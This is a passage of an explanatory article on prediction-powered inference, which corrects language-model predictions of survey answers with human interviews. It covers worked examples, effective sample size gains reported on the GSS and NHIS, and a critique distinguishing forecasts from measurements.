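Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and survey researchers have used the idea since at least the 1970s. The method works even if the model is badly biased. If every prediction were 20 degrees higher, the first term would rise by 20 and the second would fall by 20, leaving the estimate unchanged.

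Suppose the 100 people interviewed rated unions at 55 on average, and the predictions for them averaged 60. Predictions for the whole population average 62, so by chance the sample contains slightly too many people whose profiles suggest cool feelings toward unions. The correction adds this 2-point difference to the interview average of 55, giving 57.

The estimate becomes more precise because the sample no longer has to average out all the differences between people, only the part that the model fails to predict. How much this helps depends on the correlation r between predictions and answers. With many profiles and the best weighting of the predictions, n interviews are worth:

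n / (1 − r²)

If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with human answers, correcting them with 100 interviews gives an estimate about as precise as 156 interviews would give alone, since 100 / (1 − 0.6²) is about 156. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the standard error of the mean falls from 3.0 to 2.4 degrees.

The weighting matters because models often exaggerate differences between people. The researcher can multiply all the predictions by a weight. The best weight is the correlation between the predictions and the answers (r) times the standard deviation of the answers, divided by the standard deviation of the predictions. Throughout the table, r is 0.6 and the standard deviation of the answers is 30.

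| Standard deviation of predictions | Value of 100 interviews, unweighted | Best weight | Value with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 156 | 1.00 | 156 |
| 30 | 125 | 0.60 | 156 |
| 40 | 85 | 0.45 | 156 |

Without weighting, the exaggerated predictions in the last row make the estimate less precise than one based on the interviews alone. With a weight of 0.6, the estimate in the example would be 55 + 0.6 × 2 = 56.2 instead of 57.

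A correlation of 0.6 is optimistic. At the 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 survey interviews combined with predictions give an estimate as precise as 109 interviews alone. At the 0.197 of Peng and colleagues' digital twins, the equivalent is 104. Simulations built from two-hour interviews reach higher correlations, but the method needs the same information about people who were not surveyed as about those who were, and nobody has such an interview for every member of the population.

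Subtracting 5 from every prediction also corrects their overall level but doesn't change how respondents rank. A single correction can hide opposite errors, such as predictions that are 10 degrees too high for Democrats and 10 too low for Republicans. The researcher can correct each party separately, but with 50 interviews in each, the standard error of each correction is more than 3 degrees.

### How much correction gains in real surveys

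Wei and Zhu measured these gains for 37 questions in the 2022 GSS and 46 in the 2017 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS). They took the large set of profiles from the American Community Survey, which covers more than three million people in each of those years but doesn't include the questions being predicted. The profiles contained demographic and economic facts such as age, race, education, occupation and income, but not party or ideology.

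They compared several language models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, with trained models that combined regressions and random forests. The few-shot prompts had 20 examples for each GSS question and 15 for each health question. They also fine-tuned Qwen3 14B on answers from earlier years of both surveys.

| Average gain in effective sample size, for means | GSS | NHIS |
|---|---|---|
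| Trained on earlier years | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Trained on other people in the same survey | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The best language model was GPT-5 with reasoning on the GSS and GPT-5-mini on the health survey. Both were prompted, so fine-tuning Qwen3 14B on past answers apparently didn't make it the most useful language model on either survey. The averages don't separate zero-shot from few-shot prompts, so they don't show whether the 15 or 20 examples helped.

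If all 3,544 GSS respondents answered a question, a gain of 2.8% would be equal to about 99 extra interviews, and the 7.5% gain from ordinary statistical models to about 266. Part of the language models' disadvantage may come from poor scaling, because Wei and Zhu's formula uses the predictions without a weight. The gains were above 20% for views on legalizing marijuana but small for many other social and political attitudes. They were usually smaller for differences between groups, such as men and women, than for overall averages.

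Language models compared better with trained models when there was little training data. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.44. A trained model reached 0.33 with 100 people's answers, 0.46 with 1,000 and 0.49 with 5,000. GPT-5-mini therefore did almost as well as a model trained on 1,000 people's answers, far more than a small pilot survey would provide. However, health is closely tied to age and income, so the equivalent number of answers could be much lower for a thermometer rating.

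Wei and Zhu also found that the average of a language model's uncorrected predictions on the GSS differed from the survey average by up to 0.98 standard deviations. That would be about 29 degrees on a thermometer with a standard deviation of 30.

Correction also has to account for the survey's design. One simulation treated the health survey as a whole population and drew repeated samples from it. The corrected estimates had a bias of at most 0.006 standard deviations when the calculation used the survey's weights. When it ignored them, the bias reached 0.104, more than the 0.049 from using the trained model's predictions without correction.

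The people interviewed must also represent the population. If those who agree to an interview are warmer toward unions than otherwise similar people who refuse, the corrected estimate will be too warm. The model also must not have trained on the answers used to correct it. A model that had memorized the 100 interviews would show no error on them, so the correction would be zero even if its other predictions were biased. A researcher who wants to use the same interviews for both training and correction can divide the people interviewed into groups and predict each group's answers with a model trained on the other groups.

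### Prediction and measurement

Some critics object to simulated respondents even when the predictions are accurate. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) distinguishes forecasts from measurements. A forecast estimates something that will later have a definite value, such as the number of ballots for a candidate, and any method that works is acceptable. A model based on economic growth and presidential approval can forecast an election without anyone talking to a voter, but it doesn't measure what voters think. Recht accepts that language models predict very well, and says the dispute is about what their answers measure.

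Prediction-powered inference answers much of this objection for population averages. It uses interviews to measure the average answer that people would give, and the model's predictions reduce the noise in that measurement. If the researcher replaced the model with a random number generator, the corrected estimate would still be centered on the human average, but it would be less precise.

The objection still applies to individuals. If the model predicts that a woman would rate unions at 40 and nobody asks her, 40 is a forecast of an answer she never gave, even if the average for people like her is exactly right. The objection also applies to questions and years with no interviews. Kim and Lee's estimates of support for same-sex marriage in the 1970s may be good, but nobody can now interview a sample of people from 1975 to correct them. A correction measured in one year may also be wrong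 for the next, because a scandal or a strike can change people's feelings without changing their profiles.

Recht also doubts that it is clear what surveys measure, and asks why an online panel's answers should count as the truth when simulated answers differ from them. Correcting predictions with human answers can't resolve this doubt, because it treats the recorded answers as correct. If a card with nine labels leads people to write 70 when they would otherwise have written 75, the corrected estimate will also move toward 70.
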